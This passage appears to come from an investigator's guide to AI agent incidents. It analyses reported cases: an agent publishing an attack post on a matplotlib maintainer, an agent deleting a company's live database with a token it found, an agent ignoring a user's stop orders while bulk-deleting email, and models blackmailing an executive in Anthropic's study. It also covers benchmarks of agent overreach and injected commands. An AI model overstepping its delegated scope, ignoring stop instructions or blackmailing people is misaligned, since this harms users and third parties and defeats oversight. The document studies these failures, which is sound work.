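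Later data support Lewis. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at the 100 busiest accounts still active at the end of their study and found that 99 had irregular timing, though most were plainly automated. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The study included comments, which Li left out, so it doesn't repeat Li's test, but it does show that automated accounts can have irregular timing. Eziz found no dominant four-hour rhythm across the site. That is weaker evidence, because agents on four-hour timers that started at different times would not produce a clear site-wide rhythm.

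People can also change the timing of an agent's posts without touching the content. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* ran its own Moltbook agents every 20 minutes and restarted sessions by hand, sometimes at a different pace, when they hit a server or usage limit. An outsider using Li's method might count those restarts as human influence on the posts.

The opposite mistake is to treat regularly timed posts as the agent's own idea. Regular timing shows that a scheduler woke the agent, but it doesn't show who chose what the agent wrote. An owner who schedules the same advert every four hours would produce a very low CoV while controlling the content completely. *When Agents Talk* (2026) suggests that Moltbook's owners probably vary in how much freedom they give their agents.

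Very fast posting also doesn't rule out human direction. Lewis describes an agent, eudaemon_0, that published two comments of more than 700 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. Nobody typed those as they went out, but somebody could have told the agent beforehand what to argue. Li's data contain a likely example of such planning. Four accounts produced 131,399 comments, nearly all on one day, and when two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li thinks one person ran all four as a flooding campaign, although the comments were more varied than usual, which might suggest several operators. Either way, software sent the comments and a person probably planned them.

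Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that an observer who sees only a single post, its timing and the reactions to it can't prove whether the agent produced it unprompted. For any such post, the owner could have written a private instruction that led to the same text at the same time. But they consider a response more likely to be the agent's own if it follows an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction. A slow response is no evidence either way.

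The argument undermines claims of proof, but an investigator can still judge which explanation is more likely given the rest of the evidence. That an instruction could exist doesn't make it likely that somebody wrote it. Even the exception is inconclusive, because an owner could have left a standing instruction to comment on breaking news.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The change would have made some of the code run faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it.

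In a series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains why Matplotlib's maintainers rejected the agent's code. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, to limit the burden on its volunteers, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself, measured it and written up the solution, which took longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

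The agent responded by attacking Shambaugh in a post of about 1,100 words on its blog, and it linked to the post from the discussion of the rejected code. It later posted an apology. Nobody came forward as its owner, so Shambaugh asked the public to help analyse its activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code.

A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the records. They showed 59 hours of continuous activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with actions at regular intervals day and night. The attack appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was running by itself at the time, but he wrote that it was still unclear whether somebody had directed the attack. He also plotted the activity by time of day, but this was little use because the agent was often replying to other people, so the plot probably showed when Americans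 were awake.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work, and create and manage its own scheduled reminders for almost everything. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually told it to reply without checking first. By their account, they did not order the attack or read it before it went out, and they responded to the bad reception only by telling the agent to act more professionally. They left the agent running for six days after the attack.

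They also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file where OpenClaw stores an agent's personality, which the model reads at the start of each session. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to let humans or AI bully it, and not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate trickery that people use to get around a model's safety training.

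Shambaugh weighed three explanations and gave his odds for each:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence he cites for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | The 59-hour run, long posts in quick succession, the apology, no further attacks, the operator's account |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | An anonymous operator, no private logs, the chance to send messages during the run, the six-day delay |
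| A person wrote it, or prompted it in an ordinary chat, and pretended to be an agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind, Li's study of Moltbook |

The last row relies on a misreading of Li's study. Shambaugh cites it for an estimate that 54% of Moltbook's activity came from people posing as bots. The 54% was a share of classifiable accounts, not of activity, and it counted accounts as "human-influenced" even if people had merely prompted a real agent. Correcting this slightly weakens an explanation that was already given only 5%.

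The 59-hour run is strong evidence against that explanation, because hardly anyone could act at regular intervals for two and a half days without sleep. It is almost no help in choosing between the other two. An agent under orders would have left the same pattern, and the order could have been one short message sent at any point in the first eight hours.

Shambaugh considers the first explanation a little under four times as likely as the second, a judgement that has to be based on the other evidence. Some of that evidence is reasonable but weak. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like trolling, although an operator could have ordered the apology too. There was also little reason to expect the post to attract so much attention.

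Much of the remaining evidence is the operator's own account, which is unclear at the crucial point. As Shambaugh reproduces it, one passage reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The denials on either side suggest that a "not" is missing, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports the account as a denial. Still, a case that depends on testimony shouldn't also depend on guessing a missing word. The operator is more believable about the lack of supervision, since admitting to it reflects badly on them.

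The operator may have written the combative lines in SOUL.md, or the agent may have added them over time, since OpenClaw's default file invites it to update its own personality. Shambaugh suspects a mixture. The operator didn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared. But the free-speech line misspells "amendment", which looks more like a person's typing than a model's. The file also instructs the agent to tell the user about any change, so if the agent did edit it, there should have been a message.

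The agent's blog carried most of the same file, but this may not corroborate the operator's copy. The operator could post to the blog, so the two copies may have a single source. The agent's own explanations don't help much either. In one GitHub comment, it wrote both that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers and that it had deployed itself.

An outsider also can't tell which model wrote the attack. The operator rotated among models from different companies so that no single company would see everything the agent did. A request to one of those companies might turn up the relevant call, or only the calls before and after it. The operator's own machine was the most likely place to find the whole sequence, including any message sent between the rejection and the attack and any earlier versions of SOUL.md. Shambaugh had appealed for the file's history before the operator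 came forward, but he received only one version, with no dates for its edits.

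## Checking whether the action fell within what was delegated

The joinery's login let the agent send its complaint, but nobody there had given it permission to complain. An investigator has to distinguish access from permission, because logs often record only access, and an entry marked "authorised" may mean only that a password worked.

### A token that could delete a database

On Friday 24 April 2026 PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its live database in nine seconds. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The scaffold Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. When it hit mismatched credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted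 PocketOS's data.

To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, which is a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes. The volume held the live database and its backups. Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records and old emails.

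In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account and agrees that Railway's system carried out the request because the token was valid. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full access, but Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, including tokens limited to a single project and environment. He concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. That dispute affects who should answer for the loss, but not whether the agent acted within scope, because both sides agree that nobody told it to delete a database.

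Railway later recovered the data, which both parties confirmed publicly, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway also now delays deletions through this route by 48 hours so that customers can undo them. Recovering the data doesn't bring the deletion within the scope of what was delegated either.

The agent overstepped before it deleted anything, since nobody had given it the domain token for this task. When Crane asked why it had acted, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Even if the guess had been right, the agent would have deleted something without being asked. In the same explanation, the model quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. That rule doesn't literally cover a deletion at a hosting company, but that doesn't mean the agent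 was permitted to make one. The explanation is also weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards.

### An instruction to wait

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent started deleting mail in bulk. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" by 6:03. The agent carried on until she ran to the computer it was on. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the chat.

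Yue blamed compaction. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, the scaffold replaces older parts with a summary. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction in the process. Her explanation is plausible, but the screenshot doesn't show the summary, and she wasn't certain of all of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply to someone who suspected that OpenClaw's standing advice to be proactive was the cause. She said she had deleted every such line she could find but might have missed one, and that she hadn't worked that part out.

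The deletions were outside the delegated scope whichever explanation is correct. Yue's limit applied until she lifted it, even if the model no longer had the text. Her later messages would also have withdrawn any permission the agent seemed to have. The loss of the original instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored those messages. The scaffold may not have delivered them until the run ended, but confirming that would require its logs.

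To find the limit of what was delegated, an investigator should look at what the user originally wrote. The summary the model worked from is useful later, for separating the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

### How people express a limit

People set an agent's scope through single requests, standing instructions and permission policies. A single request covers the ordinary steps needed to carry it out. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of asking an agent to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. The request can reasonably be read to cover moving a generated thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days. Deleting it permanently goes further, although the user's words are the same.

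A standing instruction has to cover situations its author hasn't seen. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists two ways this can mislead an agent. An expired instruction may still look applicable, or a standing setting may contradict the user's latest request.

A permission policy is a set of rules that software applies to tool calls, usually "allow", "ask" or "deny". Claude Code has such rules for commands, file paths and web domains, as Yan (2026) notes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Unlike a prompt, a deny rule can stop an action even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. But an allow rule doesn't authorise everything it lets through. For example, a user who lets an agent spend money to book a taxi hasn't asked it to buy an airport lounge pass.

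Researchers disagree about what sets the limit of a delegation. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say an agent violates a boundary when it goes beyond what users understood they had delegated. Zhang and colleagues start from the instruction. The instruction's wording is the safer starting point for an investigation, because people's accounts of what they expected can change after something goes wrong. If the wording is vague, the user's expectations can still help to interpret it, especially if the user acted on them before the incident.

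Overstepping is a common complaint about AI agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) identified 6,623 failures in 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. In 7.5% of these failures, the agent did work outside the task, and in another 4.2% it took a consequential step without asking. Agents asked needless questions in 1.2%. These figures cover only failures that people chose to post about, so they don't show how often agents overstep.

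### What model developers publish

The companies that train models also publish rules on how a model should treat instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who builds on the model, then the user's. If an instruction leaves gaps, OpenAI expects an agent to fill in the details while carefully controlling its effects on the outside world. In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce the impact of mistakes.

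By that standard, the joinery's agent could reasonably open the delivery note without asking, because this filled in a detail. Emailing the supplier needed more care because it affected someone outside the joinery. The ranking also depends on how text is labelled. OpenClaw sends its heartbeat text as a user message, so a model that ranks text by label may give the scaffold developer's words the same authority as Dana's.

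Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, although some specialised models don't fully fit it. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* discusses an example in which a business has set Claude up to support one piece of software, and a customer asks a general coding question. Claude can typically help, because the business would probably want it to. This is a generous reading of what the business delegated, but answering an extra question usually affects nobody outside the conversation. It would be much harder to justify deleting a storage volume on the same reasoning.

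These documents can help an investigator judge whether a model followed its developer's rules. They can't show what Dana allowed.

### How often agents overstep

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to measure whether agents stay within scope when nothing blocks them. They collected 44 documented cases of overstepping and turned each into an authorization contract with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of out-of-scope actions. In one case, a user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the right fix, but it oversteps by posting sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

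They expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. Some of the pressure is ordinary, such as an urgent item next to the ones the user mentioned, or a permitted method that takes more steps than a forbidden one. In 118 tasks the pressure is malicious, such as a command planted in a document. The agent can always complete the task without overstepping. It can also ask a simulated user questions, and this user refuses out-of-scope proposals but never volunteers a warning.

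Zhang and colleagues ran every task once with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, on three scaffolds, which makes 286 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results. A person who checked 100 runs agreed with 97 of its judgements about scope. The out-of-scope rate is the share of runs that included at least one action on the contract's list, which was 1,315 of 6,864, or 19.2%. With both levels of effort combined, the rates were:

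| Model | OpenHands | OpenAI Agents SDK | Claude Agent SDK | All scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.0% | 13.5% | 18.9% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.3% | 18.9% | 17.5% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 20.5% | 20.1% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 22.9% | 26.0% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| All models | 18.1% | 19.7% | 19.6% | 19.2% |

The average differed more between models than between scaffolds, but the scaffold mattered for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped noticeably more often on the Claude Agent SDK than on the other two scaffolds. The scaffolds differ in their prompts, tools and handling of long conversations, and the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the difference.

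Zhang and colleagues go too far when they say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. Their tasks all derive from known failures and put pressure on the agent, so the rate in everyday work may well be lower. On the other hand, the judge counted only the actions listed in each contract and could have missed others. Each run had a five-minute limit, so we can learn little from the results about an agent that keeps waking itself up over weeks.

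Agents overstepped their scope in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task, so completion did not show that an agent had stayed within scope. The overall rate of overstepping was about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

Agents overstepped at similar rates whether or not doing so would cause direct harm. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in this respect, the rates were 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a gap that could be due to chance. Harmless cases still count. In an invented example from the paper, Emily asks an agent which emails she could delete, and it deletes a few promotions on its own. She loses nothing of value, but the agent has made a decision she had kept for herself.

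In 87 paired comparisons, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious injection (17.6%). More skilful attacks might reverse that result, but it is still a reason not to assume that an injected command is behind every odd action an agent takes.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, scaffold, effort and subject area. This doesn't show that asking prevented overstepping, because the agents decided when to ask and may have asked more often in tasks where the limit was easier to see. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and asked a question, it asked only after it had already overstepped.

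An agent can also behave differently when it repeats the same task. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times with each of 24 combinations of model, effort and scaffold. Agents completed the task within scope in 75.7% of single runs, but in all three runs for only 63.6% of the 720 pairings of task and combination. An investigator who reruns a task and sees the agent behave well has therefore learned little about the original run.

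### Judging an action and carrying it out

An agent might overstep because its model can't recognise the limit, or because the model recognises limits when asked about them but doesn't apply them while working. Pochampally's DelegationBench compares these two situations. It contains 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. Ten models each judged every scenario five times, choosing whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The two scenarios in each of 48 matched pairs are meant to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, or whether other people will see it.

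The models responded most strongly to what the user had requested. In one pair, the proposed action is to move a meeting, and the user has either asked for that or only asked the agent to review the calendar for conflicts. Across the 12 pairs of this kind, models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user hadn't asked for the action. Three student annotators were less strict. Their votes for acting fell from 80.6% to 52.8%, and in 8 of the 12 unrequested cases the majority still voted to act. Careful investigators may also disagree about such cases.

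The other features had smaller effects, and 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also accidentally changed something else. Agreement with the annotators was also a poor measure of judgement. A crude keyword rule, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios, agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. One model's rate of acting varied by 52.5 percentage points when the same choice was presented in five equivalent formats.

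Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often when it had to do the work than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of judgements but only 4.2% of tasks. The tasks didn't show a proposed action or mention permission, so it isn't clear which difference caused the drop. When Crane questioned the model in the PocketOS case, it was also judging an action, one that had already happened. The result suggests that its statement that it should have asked doesn't show it had recognised the limit earlier.

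Models did much better when a written rule settled whether to act or ask. Three models scored between 97.3% and 100% on synthetic cases of this kind. Each score averages a model's accuracy on cases that called for action and its accuracy on cases that called for a question. This is a good reason to write limits down. But these tests were short and the rule was available to the models throughout, whereas Yue's limit may have disappeared halfway through the work.

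### When users write the rules

Asking the user helps only if the user gives a considered answer. In August 2026 Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these actions, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those goals.

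Participants in one group approved or denied every action. In another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven extra ones, to the participant. Participants in the third first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who made the decisions | People | Extra actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about extra actions |
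|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 34 | 60% | 40% |
| A model first, then the participant | 44 | 54% | 46% |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 35 | 40% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, the group with its own rules blocked extra actions at a rate 20.1 percentage points lower than the group that decided everything individually (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap with the model-reviewed group was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

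Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then often said yes. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15.

The experiment doesn't explain why this group approved more. People in the group saw only the actions their own rules had referred to them, and the three designs differed in several ways. Yan also recruited extra people for this group alone after the random assignment, although the original random sample showed a similar gap. Nobody's real money or messages were at risk, which may have made people more willing to approve actions.

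These results weaken the case for relying on questions to the user. The simulated user in AuthorizationBench refused every out-of-scope proposal, but Yan's participants approved between 40% and 67% of the extra actions when asked.

A user's approval can change the scope of what was delegated during a run. Yan counts the lounge pass as overreach even if the participant approved it, which makes sense for measuring how well a design protects people. For an investigator, that approval brings the purchase within scope, even if it was careless, provided that the prompt described the purchase accurately.

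A written rule doesn't prove that the software enforced it. Yan also built a program that sorts tools into categories by their names and descriptions, so that rules can apply to them. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. An investigator should check both what the user intended the rule to do and what it did.

### Deciding an ambiguous case

When the trace is complete but the permission is unclear, these steps usually lead to an answer:

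1. Describe the act precisely, including its object, recipient and cost. If the agent did several things, judge each one separately. At PocketOS, using the domain token and deleting the volume are two acts.
2. Collect the user's and deployer's words that applied at that moment, including requests, standing instructions, policies, approvals and orders to stop. Use the original messages, not the scaffold's summary.
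3. If someone entitled to decide had approved this act, it was within scope. If they had forbidden it or told the agent to stop, it was outside. Where their words conflict, a later and more specific instruction normally replaces an earlier general one.
4. If their words don't settle it, check whether the agent could have done the task in an ordinary way without this act. If it could, count that against permission.
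5. Consider whether the act spent money, reached other people, exposed private data or was hard to undo. The more serious the effect, the clearer the permission needs to be. If the agent could have asked in time but didn't, treat a serious act as outside the scope.
6. Record the finding as inside, outside or unclear, and quote the words it depends on. A valid credential, a good result, the user's silence and the agent's later explanation are not permission.

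Dana had asked the agent to make sure that the Mill Lane kitchen didn't run late, and had agreed to a daily check on deliveries. Neither message mentioned spending money. Paying £85 for express delivery served her aim, and it may have been the only way to get the hinges sooner. But the agent wrote the plan to pay for it on 20 October and placed the order on 4 November, so it had fifteen days to ask her. The order was therefore outside the delegated scope, even if Dana would have said yes.

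## Separating the contributions of user, scaffold and model

The joinery's agent had no permission to spend £85 on express delivery, but that doesn't explain why it placed the order. The trace contains Dana's wish about the Mill Lane kitchen, a daily job, a scratch note and a supplier's dispatch notice. An investigator can find out which of these affected the agent's decision by changing them and running the agent again.

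### Rerunning the episode

For the 03:00 complaint, the method looks like this:

1. Define the act before looking at any results. "An email to a supplier that nobody asked for" is easier to count than "a rude complaint".
2. Restore copies of the inbox, files, memory, clock and settings as they stood at 03:00. Replace the mail tool with a dummy that reports success without sending anything.
3. Run this setup many times and record how often the act occurs.
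4. Change one component, such as Dana's instruction, a scaffold setting or the model, and run it as many times again.
5. Change the components in combination too, because one may matter only when another is present.

Hu and colleagues express a party's contribution, κ, as a difference between two probabilities:

κ = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, with that party's decisions removed)

Nobody can observe κ directly, so they suggest estimating it from replays and controlled removals. An agent without a model does nothing, so to measure the model's contribution the investigator has to substitute another model, and the result depends on which one. Similarly, comparing Dana's vague instruction with no instruction may give a different result from comparing it with a precise one.

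The starting point of the reruns matters too. If reruns of the express order begin on 4 November, the scratch note is already there, and they test only whether the agent follows its plan. They have to begin on 20 October to test whether it would make the plan. The log also has to be complete enough to recreate the situation. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent sending an email but omits an earlier attempt that a policy check had blocked. Reruns based on that log would put the agent in a different situation from the original one.

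One rerun proves little because models usually choose their words partly at random. If an agent sends an unrequested email in 26% of runs, a single rerun will show no email about three times out of four. If the true rate is 1%, even 100 reruns have a 37% chance of showing none. Telling a 1% rate from a 3% rate takes roughly 770 runs of each setup (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level), while a few dozen of each are enough to tell 1% from 26%.

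### What counts as a cause

A but-for cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. Let E(c) be 1 if the email goes out when a factor has the value c, and 0 if it doesn't. Then c is a but-for cause if, for some alternative value c′,

E(c) = 1 and E(c′) = 0.

The but-for test fails when either of two factors would have been enough on its own. Suppose Dana's checklist and the scaffold's default prompt both tell the agent to follow up on discrepancies, and either instruction alone would have led it to email the complaint. Deleting only one instruction would not have stopped the email, so neither is a but-for cause, even though deleting both would have stopped it.

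In *Causes and Explanations*, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define an actual cause in a way that handles such cases. They let the investigator set the other factors to new values, w′, before testing whether the outcome depends on c. In outline, c is an actual cause if

E(c, w′) = 1 and E(c′, w′) = 0.

Once the investigator deletes the scaffold's line, the email depends on Dana's, so Dana's line is an actual cause. The scaffold's line is also a cause, by the same reasoning. The full definition also requires that the cause include nothing superfluous, and that its effect hold even if the investigator undoes some of the changes or resets intermediate steps to what really happened.

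The safeguard about intermediate steps matters when an agent has a backup. Suppose a second job would have sent the complaint at 03:30 if the 03:00 job hadn't. The 03:00 job isn't a but-for cause, because the supplier would have received a complaint anyway. It is still an actual cause, because the complaint depends on it when we hold fixed the fact that the backup sent nothing. The safeguard prevents the backup from also counting as a cause.

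In 2015 Halpern narrowed the definition so that the investigator may hold other factors fixed only at their actual values. Under that version, the two redundant lines together are a cause, but neither is a cause on its own. An investigator who calls something "an actual cause" should therefore say which version of the definition they are using.

Hana Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), turn the idea into a number:

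degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other factors that have to change before the outcome depends on this one. A factor that isn't a cause scores 0. Each of the two redundant lines has k = 1 and scores 1/2. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other votes have to change before any single vote decides the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters scores 1, so the scores needn't add up to one.

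All these definitions assume that the factors fully determine the outcome. An agent's outcome is partly random, so the investigator has to rerun it many times to measure how often the outcome occurs, and then needs a way to divide any change in that rate among the user, scaffold and model.

### Dividing a rise in the rate

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. Applied to an agent, it means adding the components one at a time, noting how much each addition raises the rate, and averaging over every possible order. For component i the formula is

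share(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of components, S runs over every group of components that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the rate when only that group is in place. The factor with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the group S comes before i.

Suppose that until last month the joinery used an older model, Dana gave it a narrow instruction, and it ran only when she started it. Then she wrote an open-ended instruction (U, for user), somebody switched on a timer (S, for scaffold), and the joinery moved to a newer model (M). Reruns of all eight combinations give these invented rates of unrequested emails:

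| Setup | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow instruction, no timer | 1% | 3% |
| Open-ended instruction, no timer | 3% | 9% |
| Narrow instruction, timer | 2% | 6% |
| Open-ended instruction, timer | 8% | 26% |

Together, the three changes raise the rate by 25 points. If the instruction changes first, it adds 2 points (from 1% to 3%). It adds 6 after the timer alone (from 2% to 8%), 6 after the model alone (from 3% to 9%), and 20 after both (from 6% to 26%). Of the six possible orders, the instruction comes first in two and last in two, so its Shapley share is (2 + 2 + 6 + 6 + 20 + 20) / 6 = 9.3 points. The same calculation for the others gives:

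| Component | Rise when added alone | Fall when removed from the full set | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction (U) | 2 | 20 | 9.3 |
| Timer (S) | 1 | 17 | 7.3 |
| Model (M) | 2 | 18 | 8.3 |
| Total | 5 | 55 | 25 |

The effects measured by removing each component separately add up to 55 points, although the total rise was only 25, because each removal also eliminates the component's joint effects with the others. Someone who tested only the instruction could report that it accounts for 20 of the 25 points. The scaffold's developer, testing only the timer on the old setup, could reply that the timer adds just one point. Both would be right about their own experiment, which is a good reason to run all eight combinations.

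The Shapley shares add up to 25 points, but only because of a convention. The three changes' individual effects total 5 points. Pairs of changes add another 10, and the last 10 appear only when all three are present. Shapley's formula splits each joint effect equally among the changes that produce it. That rule is reasonable, but rerunning the experiment can't show that an equal split is correct.

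The shares also depend on how the investigator counts components. Suppose the timer consists of two settings, a schedule and a default prompt, and neither has any effect without the other. If the investigator counts them separately, the scaffold's combined share rises from 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the instruction's falls to 7.8 and the model's to 7.2, even though the agent's behavior is unchanged.

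Above all, the shares don't measure blame, which also depends on what each party could have foreseen. The instruction has the largest share, but Dana may not have known about the timer. Whoever changed the model may have read a warning that it was quick to send email. The table also omits anyone who should have added a check on outgoing mail, unless the investigator includes the missing check as a component. The shares describe a rate, so they can't show what set off a particular email, and some of the emails would have gone out under the old setup too.

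### The same model in different scaffolds

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, varied the instruction, the scaffold and the model in real products. In one of their scenarios, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a folder that holds some temporary files and the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Deleting the temporary files completes the task, while deleting the passwords goes beyond it. They ran 500 scenarios on 15 combinations of scaffold and model, about 7,500 runs in all, and used fixed rules to detect actions outside the user's request. Three of the models ran in all four scaffolds:

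| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overreach rate of the three models in Claude Code and the lowest in Codex CLI, so any estimate of how much Sonnet contributed to an overreach has to specify the scaffold. The gaps between scaffolds are much wider than those in AuthorizationBench. OpenHands had the lowest rate with every model while completing slightly more tasks than the other scaffolds, so its low rate isn't explained by doing less work.

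Qu and colleagues credit OpenHands' practice of asking before it continues. But they had switched off confirmation prompts in OpenHands, Claude Code and Codex CLI, so it isn't clear which part of OpenHands made the difference. The 27.7% is also uncertain, because that combination may have had far fewer than 500 runs. A table in the paper's appendix reports that 8.8% of its runs included a critical action, which would be 44 out of 500, but the same table counts only 14 critical actions. Without that combination, Sonnet's rate still ranges from 1.1% to 10.4%.

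All the rates are probably somewhat high. When people rechecked 50 runs, they agreed with 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged.

To test the effect of the instruction, Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a paragraph that spelled out what the user had consented to. Removing it raised the rate from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. The effect was much smaller in the set of 500, which also varied the wording, the files and other features. There, the rate with GLM-4.6 was 14.4% where the prompt set no limit and 11.8% where it set an explicit one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The results from the 76 scenarios were also unstable, since a second run with another random seed gave MiniMax 6.6% without the paragraph instead of 21.1%. Stating the limit probably does help in some tasks,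 but these results don't justify expecting a 17-point difference in other cases.

Qu and colleagues also report that pairs of scenario features, such as prompt style and file layout, moved the rate by up to 14.4 points, more than single features did. This may be noise, though it resembles the joint effects in the joinery example. Splitting 500 scenarios by two features leaves about 55 in each group. Even if the features had no effect, the highest and lowest of three such groups would differ by about 7.6 points on average. The paper gives an average gap for each of ten pairs of features, and the mean of those ten figures is also 7.6 points. The evidence for a joint effect of scaffold and model is much stronger.

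*SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark, ran four scaffolds with five models and found overreach in 19.51% of benign tasks over 10,000 runs. It generates scenarios specifically to bring out this behaviour, so its rate is a poor guide to how often agents overreach in ordinary work.

### Changing the goal in the prompt

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment, in which models managed email for an invented company. A model would learn that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The most capable models often blackmailed the executive. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's plans, the model behaved safely. Either one alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models. This is a practical example of redundant causes, in which deleting only the threat could leave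 the behaviour in place and make the threat look irrelevant.

*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* repeats the blackmail scenario with seven smaller models. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed the executive in 28% of runs, Ministral 8B in 18% and Llama 3.1 70B in 3%, while three models never did. Adding three lines to the prompt that encouraged the model to use everything it knew, including personal information, raised Ministral's rate by 50 points to 68% and Gemma's by 33 points to 61%. Those lines come close to suggesting blackmail, so the result shows how much a permissive prompt can raise the rate, but not what a merely vague one like Dana's would do.

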